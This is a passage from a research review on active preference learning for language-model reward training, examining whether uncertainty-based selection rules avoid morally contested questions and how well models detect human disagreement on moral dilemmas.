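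Other rules select pairs of responses with a large gap between their rewards. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on raters' choices without a separate reward model. A response's implied reward is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed its probability. Their score, called preference certainty, is the absolute difference between the implied rewards of two responses. They reason that the model learns a lot from the correction if it is confident and the rater disagrees. DPO also makes its largest updates on the examples that the model gets most wrong.

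*ActiveUltraFeedback* compares both approaches. Its InfoMax rule selects the pair with the widest range of plausible values for the chance that one response beats the other. Its DeltaUCB rule uses only the top of that range, so it selects the pair in which one response has the highest plausible chance of winning. Suppose the model estimates every response's score to within one point either way. For the two replies about assisted dying, with an expected gap of zero, the chance that reply A wins lies between 12% and 88%. For a pair with an expected gap of three, the better response's chance lies between 73% and 99%. Of these two pairs, InfoMax would select the first and DeltaUCB the second.

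InfoMax scores the disputed pair, which is about assisted dying, at 0.76 and the clear-cut pair at 0.26, so it selects the disputed pair. DeltaUCB scores the disputed pair at 0.88 and the clear-cut pair at 0.99, and preference certainty scores them at 0 and 3, so both strategies select the clear-cut pair. Votes gradually change InfoMax's choice. Once the model's estimates of the disputed replies' scores are precise to within a tenth of a point, that pair's InfoMax score is only 0.10, and InfoMax ranks a clear-cut pair that nobody has judged above it.

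Rules that select pairs with large predicted gaps therefore avoid an even split as soon as the model predicts one, whether or not it has more to learn about the question. They avoid such a pair more strongly than information gain does, but the suspicion about subtracting aleatoric uncertainty doesn't apply to them because they never calculate it. Prediction errors may limit this avoidance. Zhang and colleagues' study of diverging preferences found that reward models often predict a clear winner on pairs that divide raters, and these rules could select such a pair until enough votes have shrunk the predicted gap.

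Two other scores measure how much the language model's own output varies. Muldrew and colleagues also rank prompts by the entropy of the model's responses, which they estimate by adding up the log-probabilities of the words in eight samples. This score rises with the length of the responses as well as their variety, and it does not depend on raters.

*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses variation in a model's answers to decide whether the model itself or an expensive judge, standing in for a human, labels each question. The model answers each question eight times. It labels the response with the most common final answer as preferred and the response with the rarest as rejected. If the most common answer has a small share of the eight, the question may go to the judge. A question with a consistent answer may also go to the judge if it looks unlike the ones the judge has already confirmed,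 since a model can make the same mistake every time. The remaining consistent questions keep the model's labels.

On the assisted-dying question, this kind of routing would depend on whether the model wavers. A model that answered "permissible" eight times out of eight would count as reliable, and unless the question looked unusual, no person would ever see it. Half of the population might disagree, but the model's consistency contains no information about that. Xu and colleagues support the mixture of labels with a theorem that also presupposes a right answer. The judge's $N_o$ labels are always correct, and the model's $N_{ai}$ labels are wrong at random with probability $\epsilon$, below one half. A system trained only on the judge's labels then falls short of the best possible one by at least

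$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{N_{ai}(1-2\epsilon)^2}{N_o}}$$

times as much as a system trained on both. With three model labels for every judge label and an error rate of 10%, that factor is 1.7. When raters' values conflict, there is no correct label from which to measure $\epsilon$.

### Prompts or only pairs of responses

A strategy that selects responses but not prompts can't skip a topic. Asghari and colleagues go through 200,000 training prompts in order and request one choice between two responses for each. *ActiveUltraFeedback* also requests one comparison per prompt, after collecting responses from 30 language models. If a prompt asks about assisted dying, a judge will compare two responses to it under either system.

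However, the comparison may not be about the moral issue. Thirty responses make 435 pairs. Suppose some of the responses permit assisted dying, some oppose it, and one is garbled. A rule that selects for large gaps would pair a well-written response with the garbled one. The judge would prefer the well-written one whatever its position, so the dataset would contain a vote on an assisted-dying prompt that gives no information about the judge's view of assisted dying. Counting topics would not reveal this kind of avoidance. Both papers name the selection of prompts as a next step, which could remove the topic from the dataset as well.

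The other methods already select prompts. On one of their tasks, Muldrew and colleagues generate a pair of responses for each of 2,048 prompts and get labels for the 128 that score highest, so 94% of the prompts in a round go unlabelled. Xu and colleagues send 300 questions per round to the judge. Under either method, a low score can keep a contested prompt out of the labelled set.

BAL-PM selects a prompt and a pair of responses together, from a pool of about 14,000 prompts that each have several pairs. Its variety term gives some protection to unusual topics. If assisted dying is rare in the pool and the system hasn't yet selected anything like it, a prompt about it gets a high bonus even if the BALD score is low. The term protects contested comparisons less well, because the bonus is the same for every pair of responses to a prompt, so BALD alone decides which pair the rater sees. The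 bonus also shrinks as similar prompts enter the dataset.

### Could the experiments have shown avoidance?

An experiment can show that a feedback strategy avoids morally contested questions only if the raters hold conflicting values, the strategy can skip questions they disagree on, and someone checks which questions it skipped.

Asghari and colleagues' experiment lacks the first condition. They simulated every choice with a reward model, based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, that others had trained on real human feedback. It gives each response one score and draws choices from the Bradley-Terry model, so it can't represent one group with a score gap of +3 and another with a gap of −3. An even split therefore always means that two responses are equally good, and ignoring it is the right policy because further votes would only confirm the tie.

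AI judges remove disagreement in a similar way. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a single language model rates each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the response with the higher average wins. Muldrew and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge which of two film reviews was more positive, or which of two summaries better covered the main points of a forum post. They picked GPT-4 partly for its consistency. When they requested the same 50 labels twice, GPT-4's answers matched more than 90% of the time, against about 60% for the cheaper GPT-3.5. Consistency is a sensible reason to choose a judge for summaries, but it favours judges whose labels show little disagreement.

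Xu and colleagues used GPT-5 as the expensive judge and gave it the reference answers to mathematics and physics problems. They list the restriction to tasks with objective answers as a limitation.

Only BAL-PM's main tests used existing human labels for language-model responses. Melo and colleagues took the labels from a large collection of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and news articles, and they note that labellers in this kind of work typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. Real disagreement could therefore affect the selection, though most of it presumably concerns what makes a good summary. Their main measure is the average log-likelihood on a test set, which is the average log loss with the sign reversed. A model could do well on that average while predicting badly on the pairs that divide people.

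| Method | What it selects | Who answers in the main tests | Could the tests show avoidance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain for robots, Bıyık and colleagues | Pairs of movements | Simulated users and 27 participant places, one reward each | No, because no reward pools several people |
| Preference certainty and entropy, Muldrew and colleagues | Prompts, each with one pair | GPT-4 | No, because there is one judge |
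| BAL-PM, Melo and colleagues | Prompt and pair together | People comparing summaries | Partly, if someone compared the selected pairs with rates of disagreement |
| Variance in predicted choice, Asghari and colleagues | A pair for every prompt | One simulated reward | No, because there are no conflicting groups |
| InfoMax and DeltaUCB, *ActiveUltraFeedback* | A pair for every prompt | One AI judge | No, because there is one judge |
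| Routing by consistency, Xu and colleagues | Prompts to send to the judge | GPT-5 with reference answers | No, because every question has a correct answer |

### Does active selection beat random choice?

Random selection draws contested questions in proportion to their share of the pool and takes almost no computation. If active selection saves few labels, a developer has little reason to accept any distortion it introduces.

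BAL-PM has the best evidence with human labels. It needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same quality of prediction on the Reddit summaries, and 68% fewer on the news summaries, which tested it on unfamiliar material. Plain BALD did no better than random selection on Reddit, and Melo and colleagues report that an earlier attempt by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had also found no benefit. The problem was that BALD selected whole batches by individual scores, so prompts were repeated and only about 70% of those in a batch were distinct. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter language model with models of 70 and 140 billion parameters left both results much the same. In this case, then, discounting noise did not reduce the number of labels needed on familiar material until the researchers added a term that doesn't depend on raters' answers.

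The gains from preference certainty are smaller, and a later test did not reproduce them. Muldrew and colleagues found that preference certainty raised win rates by 1 to 6 percentage points on average. After 512 labels, for example, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 60% of the time, compared with 56% under random selection. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) combined the entropy and certainty scores in the same way and tested them on newer models of up to 7 billion parameters, using several AI judges. They found no consistent improvement in win rate.

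Random selection sometimes did clearly better. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, a small Qwen model beat its starting version 85% of the time when trained on random pairs and 66% of the time when trained on actively selected pairs. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per round, 181 seconds against 9. Its clearest benefit was stability. A small Gemma model trained on random pairs lost an average of nearly ten percentage points of accuracy on general benchmarks because some of its runs collapsed, and active selection prevented that loss. Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models already produce pairs informative enough that a random sample will do, but they tested only this one active rule.

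Their results also give a reason to distrust win rates from AI judges. In one run, the Gemma model's responses to 16 sample prompts got shorter until all of them were empty, while the win rate the judge gave the model rose above 70%.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* found a large advantage for some active rules, but not for InfoMax, which seeks uncertainty. Averaged over four benchmarks, the fine-tuned model improved by 0.046 with random pairs, 0.016 with InfoMax and 0.120 with DeltaUCB. InfoMax was slightly better than random selection for training reward models (0.297 against 0.278), but the difference is just below the 0.02 that the paper treats as meaningful. The paper's explanation is that two answers far apart in quality give a cleaner training signal than two similarly strong ones. The advantage of active rules depends partly on the training method, since random selection performed remarkably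 well with two alternatives to DPO once the dataset was large.

This is the more worrying result for the question of disagreement, because developers who follow benchmark scores would adopt a rule that favors pairs with a clear winner and gives low priority to pairs that split people evenly. The four benchmarks cover mathematics, instruction following, factual knowledge and general preference, so their scores would barely reflect the neglect of evenly split pairs.

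Asghari and colleagues report the largest reduction in the number of choices needed. Their system matched conventional training on 200,000 choices with fewer than 20,000, and they project a thousandfold reduction at a million choices. That comparison includes the benefit of updating both models continuously as choices arrive. A closer test of selection compares their system with a version that also updates continuously but picks two of the 16 responses at random. Selecting the two by variance, a measure of uncertainty, did substantially better, at least when a single reward generates the answers.

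The routing results also need to be read with caution. After four rounds, Xu and colleagues' method brought a Llama model to 43.6% on school mathematics problems, compared with 34.6% for random selection. But the method also trains on the model's own labels and on new questions that the model writes. Without those additions, training on the questions it selected for the judge gave 36.4%. On harder mathematics, those questions gave 11.95%, marginally below the 12.07% for random selection, but on physics they gave 13.5%, compared with 9.6%. One of the comparisons is also doubtful, because Xu and colleagues describe Muldrew's certainty rule as selecting pairs with low confidence, which is the reverse of the original.

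Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared selection rules across five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. The tasks were simulated movements, such as running, twirling a pen and navigating a maze, and noisy choices were generated from a known reward. With 60 questions per task, information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random selection under all five methods. Selecting by entropy and selecting by variance across the ensemble (essentially the DeepMind rule) each did worse than random selection under at least one. The benefit of a rule therefore depends on how well the model's uncertainty is estimated.

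Zhou and Biyik also trained the five methods on choices from a crowd of real people. None predicted the choices well, which they attribute to the crowd's preferences forming several clusters. Their own method represents uncertainty about the reward as a bell curve with a single peak, and they say they designed it mainly to learn from one person. They list the neglect of minority preferences among its possible harms. The crowd result doesn't show that any rule avoided the comparisons on which people differed, because a model with one reward for everybody could predict poorly even if the rule had selected all of those comparisons.

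## Can models tell moral disagreement from their own ignorance?

A feedback strategy can discount disagreement only if its model can detect it, and current models do this poorly. In tests on images, a network's estimates of uncertainty from ambiguous data and from gaps in its training usually rise and fall together. Standard reward models predict a clear winner between responses that divide raters, and language models overstate how much people agree on close moral dilemmas. A strategy will therefore collect more votes on a contested question if its model confuses disagreement with a gap in training, and none if the model predicts agreement.

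### Checking the estimates against repeated human labels

Because several people had labelled each of their images, Paplhám and colleagues could also check whether a model's uncertainty matches real disagreement. One of their datasets, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. If thirty people label a picture "cat" and twenty label it "dog", the researchers treat 60% and 40% as the true probabilities. They treat the spread of the labels as the true aleatoric uncertainty. They use the model's regret, its extra loss compared with predicting the true probabilities, as the reference for epistemic uncertainty.

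They tested fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty. Some compare the predictions of several separately trained networks, and others switch off random parts of one network to see how much its predictions change. A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's own ignorance, should be highest on the images with the most regret. But with squared loss on CIFAR-10H, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the labels, identified those images better than the epistemic estimate for ten of the fourteen methods, and equally well for two more.

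Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, had already found the epistemic and aleatoric estimates hard to tell apart. They applied the entropy decomposition behind BALD to twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For every method, the two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means they order the images identically. Selecting images by the epistemic estimate would therefore give nearly the same set as selecting by the aleatoric one. Almost all the methods also tracked human disagreement only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 between the estimate and the spread of people's labels.

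Mucsányi and colleagues regard the high correlations as a failure of the decomposition. They accept that some correlation is unavoidable, because ImageNet has relatively few ambiguous images and networks therefore train on them less, but they estimate that this accounts for a correlation of 0.45 at most. Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities can also be strongly correlated. On CIFAR-10H their correlation is 0.87, so even a perfect method would produce two similar rankings.

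Each interpretation fits one of the datasets. On ImageNet, the estimates are more alike than the quantities they are meant to measure. Mucsányi and colleagues also found correlations of at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods on CIFAR-10, whose test images make up CIFAR-10H. The true quantities there are so strongly correlated that similar estimates don't necessarily indicate failure. Paplhám and colleagues used two datasets on which total error and regret clearly differ, so separate estimates could have been useful. But the best weighted combination of a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal ranking than its best single estimate, and remained far from it.

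Part of the true correlation probably comes from training. A network trained on one label per image learns to predict a single class confidently. If people disagree about the image, that prediction is far from the true share of people choosing each label, so their disagreement increases regret. When Paplhám and colleagues trained networks on everyone's labels instead, the median correlation between total error and regret fell from 0.95 to 0.76.

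Zhang and colleagues note that reward models are commonly trained on the majority choice for each pair of responses. Such a model may be most wrong about the vote share on questions that divide people. A perfect measure of its ignorance would then give contested questions a high score, so an information-seeking strategy that used this measure would favor them rather than avoid them. But collecting more majority labels would not correct the model's error, because those labels don't record how the votes split.

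### Why finding ignorance is not enough

Even choosing images by their true regret did little or no better than random choice in most of Paplhám and colleagues' labelling tests. The network started with 500 labelled images in most cases and received 500 more in each of eight rounds. Choosing by true regret gave lower average accuracy than random choice on six of seven datasets when each image had one label, and stayed within 3% of random choice when all annotators' labels were used. Ordinary scores computed from the same network, such as the entropy of its prediction, did better than true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons. On images of plankton with one label each, average accuracy was 87.2% with random choice, 85.6% with true regret and 88.7% with the best ordinary score, which favours images whose two most likely classes are nearly tied.

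Regret measures how wrong the model is about one image, so a very unusual image can have high regret even if its label would teach the model nothing about the rest. The ideal score for choosing a single label is the expected error reduction, meaning the average fall in error across all images after retraining with that label. Computing it would require retraining the model with every possible label for each candidate image.

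High-regret images did worse than random choice mostly in the early rounds, which the average doesn't show. After the last round, the networks trained on high-regret images were ahead of random choice on five of the seven one-label datasets. True regret also did better than random choice with all fourteen methods on a dataset of faces whose apparent age people had guessed.

Choosing the images that divided people most, as measured by true aleatoric uncertainty, came last in 11 of 14 comparisons with random choice, true regret and true total error. The comparisons covered seven datasets, each with two kinds of training labels. On the plankton images, this method gave 80.0%.

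There are good reasons to doubt that this result carries over to moral judgements, though it would be a strong argument against asking people contested questions if it did. The accuracy measure compares each prediction with the majority label, so learning that people are divided doesn't improve a network's score. The images also have no moral content. Two people who disagree about a blurred plankton would normally accept that it belongs to one species or the other, and a sharper picture might settle which.

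### What a prediction alone cannot reveal

A more basic problem for language models is that no formula applied only to their predicted probabilities can separate ignorance from real variety in the answers, as Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty*. Suppose a model gives A and B a 50% chance each. If people split evenly, the prediction is perfect, but if everybody would choose A, it is wrong by 1 bit. A formula whose only input is those two figures must return the same result in both cases.

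When every question has one correct answer, a model's uncertainty is a sign of ignorance, because a perfect model would be certain. Tomov and colleagues point out that researchers have tested most uncertainty methods on such questions. They instead used factual questions with several correct answers, such as naming a princess in *Frozen*. They estimated each answer's true share from how often it occurs with the subject in a body of data, which gave 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna. On these questions, the methods' ability to find the model's errors fell almost to chance. Methods that compare several models also failed.

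*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) similarly finds that even a combination of uncertainty scores doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Adding a classifier that predicts whether a question is ambiguous did make the model's errors easier to detect. The classifier worked best on a dataset where people had carefully labelled the ambiguous questions. A developer could train a similar classifier for contested questions, but people would first have to answer enough questions to show which ones are contested.

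### How much disagreement between raters is moral?

Most disputes between raters are not about morality. Zhang and colleagues developed their ten categories of causes from 100 disputed pairs in each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Three of them then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

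| Class | Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
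| Refusals | Whether a response is safe | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Whether the model is capable of the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or garbled output | 14% | 24% |

A dispute can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. More than 75% of the disputes involved factors such as an unclear task, length or complexity.

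Disputes about safety, or about whether or how to refuse, make up at most 41% of the disputes in MultiPref and 4% in HelpSteer2, assuming these categories don't overlap. Raters disagreed on 39% of all pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, so even if all these disputes were moral, they would account for at most 16% and 1% of all pairs. The true share of moral disputes is probably much lower in both datasets. One of the examples, about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, is plainly moral, but two refusals may differ only in tone or in the help they offer.

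Refusals are much more common among the most divisive prompts. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the spread of raters' scores, then used it to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests to chatbots. For 42% of the 50 prompts with the highest predicted spread, some models complied and others refused. The comparison with the table is loose, because each WildBench prompt had responses from five models. Still, it suggests that penalising predicted disagreement could affect refusal decisions, including those that involve moral questions, far more than their small share of all disputes implies.

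### How reward models and AI judges score disputed pairs

A standard reward model can predict almost as clear a winner when raters strongly disagree as when they agree. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict helpfulness ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. When raters agreed on the better response, its predicted ratings for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average. The difference was still 1.34 points when some raters strongly favoured one response and others strongly favoured the other, but only 0.86 points when most raters called the pair a tie.

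The researchers then tested whether a small reward gap could identify the pairs with strong disagreement. They measured how often a randomly chosen disputed pair had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen other pair. For the standard reward models this was 40% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Training on every rater's choice instead of the majority's made no real difference.

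This weakens a prediction from the mathematics, where an even split gave a reward gap of zero. Uncertainty sampling selects pairs with small gaps, so it would not favour disputed pairs with these reward models. Rules that select pairs with large gaps might choose slightly more disputed pairs than random selection would.

AI judges have the same problem. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 76% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters disagreed most, 73% of those on which they agreed about the winner, and 43% of those they agreed were ties. When raters disagreed about pairs in which one response complied and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant one 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. If such a judge replaces the raters, the dataset will contain firm answers to questions that divided people.

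Reward models can do somewhat better if they predict a range of opinions. Zhang and colleagues built one that estimates an average and a spread for each response's reward, and another that estimates the probability of each rating. These models ranked a disputed pair as more divisive than another pair 58% to 65% of the time. That is better than chance, but a selection rule that relied on these rankings would still misjudge a large share of pairs.

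### Can language models predict how people will split?

Language models train on large amounts of human argument, so they might be able to predict when raters will disagree without seeing their votes. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this in 60 setups that varied the model's size, the prompt and the type of reasoning. The models estimated the proportion $p$ of raters who would apply a label. Ni and colleagues compared $p(1-p)$, which is highest for an even split, with the same quantity calculated from the real votes.

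The results depended heavily on the task. The best correlation was 0.46 for hate speech but only 0.23 for the preferences in HelpSteer2, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in disagreement. Small models trained on thousands of human labels reached 0.55 for hate speech and almost zero for HelpSteer2. Some of the shortfall is due to the data, because a handful of raters gives only a rough estimate of how divided a population is.

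The models also did badly on a set of HelpSteer2 pairs where at least a third of the raters were in the minority. The best average error in predicting the vote share was 18 percentage points, while answering 50% every time would never have been off by more than 17. The comparison is a little unfair, because the models weren't told that all these pairs were divisive, but it shows how often they predicted a one-sided vote when people were split.

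Ni and colleagues compared asking a model directly for a percentage with sampling ten answers and counting them. Asking directly tracked human disagreement better in 95% of their comparisons, while sampling was better at predicting the majority's label. The first result is a problem for systems that route questions by consistency, such as the one by Xu and colleagues, because they depend on sampled answers.

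On the most divided items, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, did better than conventional models in only 18% of comparisons. Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because conventional models improved when prompted to think step by step. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek's reasoning model and its conventional model made different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the labelling guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, whereas the conventional model took people's different backgrounds into account.

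More favourable evidence comes from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which compared 13 language models with human coders on texts from a range of studies. In the studies with more reliable coding, the models agreed with a human coder about 89% of the time on clear texts and 66% on ambiguous ones. So the models depart from human labels more often on texts that also divide people. This doesn't show that a model can identify those texts in advance, because its agreement with any one person would fall on a divisive text even if it labelled the text with complete confidence.

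### Language models on moral dilemmas

Models' moral judgements match people's least closely on the questions that divide people most. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe something they did and ask whether it was acceptable. The dataset contains 51,776 human judgements. Each of ten language models judged every dilemma as many times as people had, and the researchers compared how often the model and the people found the behaviour acceptable.

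The models' answers came close to the human proportions when at least 90% of people agreed. On dilemmas that split people almost evenly, OpenAI's GPT models were off by an average of 34 percentage points, and they usually answered "acceptable". If people were split exactly evenly, an error of that size would mean giving the same verdict 84% of the time. Mixing the answers of all the models reduced the error to about 30 points.

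Models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons into 60 moral values, and the ten most common accounted for 82% of models' mentions but only 35% of people's. When prompts included values that people had cited in similar dilemmas, the match between models' and people's judgements improved by 64%. Models can therefore produce more varied judgements, but here the variety came from human data.

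These figures are a limited test of whether models can detect moral disagreement. People who comment on Reddit choose which dilemmas to answer, so they may not represent a wider population. Asking models to estimate the vote also worked better in Ni and colleagues' tests, but Russo and colleagues sampled only the models' own verdicts.

Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, measured confidence more directly, from the probabilities that 32 open models gave to each option in a dilemma where a driverless car's brakes have failed and it must hit one of two groups. People strongly prefer to save the larger group, but are much less certain whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most of the models were about equally confident on both issues. Confidence varied more between models than between issues, with most Gemma models confident throughout and Llama models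 generally hesitant. A rule that selected questions by this confidence would depend more on the developer's choice of model than on which questions people dispute.

Kwon and colleagues also made the models less certain by switching off random parts of them as they answered. At the higher of the two settings, this brought 24 of the 32 models closer to human preferences. Much of the original confidence was evidently unwarranted, but adding noise doesn't identify which dilemmas are contested. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) finds a similar pattern in decisions about who should receive a donated organ, where models can match people in clear cases but diverge sharply in contested ones.

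### What imperfect detection does to the avoidance

When an ensemble of networks gets a contested question wrong, the error can make the question either more or less likely to be selected. The table scores four cases by information gain. The third column is the score, and the fourth is how far the ensemble's average prediction is from the real vote.

| Predicted chance of A | Real vote | Information gain | Error | Effect on selection |
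|---|---|---|---|---|
| All networks 50% | Even split | 0 bits | 0 bits | Avoids a contested question, as intended |
| Half 90%, half 10% | Even split | 0.53 bits | 0 bits | Selects a contested question as if it were unlearned |
| All networks 95% | Even split | 0 bits | 1.2 bits | Skips a contested question as if it were settled |
| All networks 50% | Everyone chooses A | 0 bits | 1 bit | Skips an agreed question as if it were contested |

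In the second case, the suspected avoidance of contested questions is weaker. The system would keep requesting votes on the two replies about the dying father until the networks' predictions converged. The image studies suggest that this case could be common, because their epistemic estimates tended to be high wherever their aleatoric estimates were.

The third case is more worrying, and the results for reward models and moral dilemmas make it plausible. The question gets a low score because the networks all wrongly predict that nearly everyone prefers reply A. Subtracting aleatoric uncertainty barely lowers the score, since the model predicts so little disagreement. No new votes come in to correct the prediction, and training continues to reward reply A. Replacing information gain with total entropy would help only slightly, because the entropy of a 95% prediction is also low.

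In the mathematical analysis, avoidance was strongest when a model could predict how divided raters would be. The low correlations for HelpSteer2 suggest that this effect is weak on ordinary preference data. It may be stronger for moral questions if a model can recognise them by topic, as it partly can with hate speech, but the dilemma studies did not directly test whether models could predict the vote.

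Better detection of moral disagreement might not bring more contested questions to raters. If a reward model accurately predicted that raters would split evenly on assisted dying, it would no longer treat the question as settled, but a strategy based on information gain would then give the question lower priority, as its designers intended. Such strategies could therefore avoid contested questions more as reward models improve.

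## How well does active learning elicit one person's moral judgements?

One person can be divided over a moral question, as a population can. In simulations, active learning finds a person's moral priorities with fewer questions than random selection, as long as those priorities stay fixed and fit the form of the model. It loses most of this advantage if the priorities vary from one question to the next, as they might in someone who is morally ambivalent. Studies of kidney allocation show that people do change their answers, most often on difficult choices, and active learning tends to ask about those choices, at least at first.

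### Simulated people with known priorities

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested active learning on simulated people, whose true priorities they could compare with the estimates. Each simulated person repeatedly chooses between two cases, such as two patients who need the only available kidney. A case has $d$ features, such as years on the waiting list, and its utility is a weighted sum of them:

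$$u(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

The person chooses the case with the higher utility. In most of the simulations, the weights are random numbers between −1 and 1, and each feature ranges from 1 to 10. Keswani and colleagues varied the number of features from 3 to 15 and the number of comparisons from 5 to 50, with 50 simulated people in each setting.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) estimates the weights from the answers. It fits the boundary that best separates the comparisons in which the person chose the first case from those in which they chose the second. The main measure is accuracy, the share of 1,000 new comparisons on which the estimated weights predict the person's choice.

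The researchers compared random questions with two active rules, each of which scores 1,000 random candidates and asks the one that scores best. The SVM rule, a form of uncertainty sampling, picks the comparison whose two options have the closest estimated utilities. BALD also favours near-ties but, unlike the SVM rule, stops favouring a near-tie once it has estimated the utility gap precisely.

When the simulated people had stable weights and made no errors, both active rules beat random questions in every setting. Keswani and colleagues then broke these assumptions one at a time.

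### Priorities that change partway

People often work out what they think about an unfamiliar kind of choice by making it a few times. To imitate this, the researchers had each simulated person switch to new weights after a set number of comparisons, such as 10, 20 or 30. Some kept only their most important feature, as a person might to save effort. Some went from using one feature to using all of them, and others switched to entirely new weights, as if they had adopted different moral norms.

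Both active rules were ahead of random selection until people switched how they weighed the features. When people switched early from five features to only the most important one, BALD was ahead again within ten more comparisons. With ten features and a switch after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active rules did about as well as random selection or worse for the rest of the run. An entirely new set of weights was the hardest change to recover from. Both rules recovered well when people only narrowed their attention to their four most important features.

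Active rules recover slowly because they use earlier answers to choose each new question. Outdated answers therefore distort both the choice of questions and the estimate of the weights, whereas under random selection they distort only the estimate. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving older ones less weight, but a developer would need to know that the person's views were likely to change and that the later views were the ones to keep.

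### Models of the wrong form

A weighted sum may also misdescribe how someone judges. Keswani and colleagues cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argued that the moral weight of one factor can depend on the others. For example, a person might care more about a patient's dependents if the patient is young. The researchers simulated people whose judgements involve such interactions, people who follow if-then rules such as giving priority to anyone over 50, and people who consider a feature missing from the model.

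With if-then rules, BALD was marginally better than random selection when there were many features, and both active methods tended to be no better or worse than random selection when there were few. Active learning still outperformed random selection when the person used only a few interactions. Missing features lowered the accuracy of all three methods and reduced the differences between them.

If a model lacks a relevant feature, a consistent person can look undecided. Suppose a rater always favours the parent of the youngest child, but the model records only the number of children. The rater will make different choices in comparisons where the patients' recorded features are the same, and the model can only treat the difference as aleatoric uncertainty, even though the rater has no doubts.

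*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) proposes learning models that more closely follow how people actually make decisions. It notes that kidney allocation has no ground truth, so the user has to understand and evaluate how such a model decides in order to check it. Accurate predictions alone would not show that the model had captured the person's reasons.

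### Slips and ambivalence

For noisy answers, Keswani and colleagues simulated two different sources of error. With response noise, the person works out both utilities correctly, but a random error $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ then disturbs the choice. They choose A if

$$u(A) - u(B) + \varepsilon > 0$$

With preference noise, the person draws new weights for every comparison from a normal distribution centred on their usual ones, with a variance of $\sigma^2/d$ for each weight.

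The difference appears when the stakes rise. Suppose a person usually gives a weight of 0.6 to each dependent and 0.5 to each year of waiting. Patient B has waited one extra year for each extra dependent that patient A has. The table gives the chance that the person chooses patient A, as they usually would, when $\sigma$ is 1.

| Extra dependents for A and extra years for B | Usual utility gap | With response noise | With preference noise |
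|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 58% | 54% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 66% | 54% |
| 8 | 0.8 | 79% | 54% |

Response noise behaves like a slip of attention. It adds a fixed amount of error, so it rarely changes an answer when one option is clearly better. Preference noise grows in proportion to the considerations being traded off, so making both four times as large leaves the person exactly as likely to switch options.

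Similarly, someone who is morally ambivalent can understand every fact about the two patients and still not have settled how much weight to give dependents relative to waiting time. Someone torn about assisted dying may give more weight to the father's choice on one day and to the duty not to kill on another. Strengthening both considerations would not make the case easier.

BALD remained more accurate than random selection even at high levels of response noise, and with $\sigma$ at 2 it was ahead after as few as 20 comparisons. The SVM rule lost its advantage as response noise increased. With preference noise, both active rules did about as well as random selection at almost every level tested, and better only when the noise was small compared with the range of the weights.

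One likely reason is that the tested version of BALD already assumes response noise. It models each answer as a utility gap plus an error of fixed size, so it can account for unreliable answers to near-ties, but it has no term for an error that grows with the size of the trade-off.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the same $\sigma$ produces far more errors as preference noise than as response noise. With ten features spread evenly over their range and $\sigma$ at 2, response noise reverses about 8% of a simulated person's answers to random comparisons, while preference noise reverses about 26%. Preference noise would reverse about 8% with $\sigma$ near 0.5. Active learning gained little at almost every non-zero level of preference noise, so the amount of noise probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but a test with equal error rates would show this more clearly.

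### How often people change their own answers

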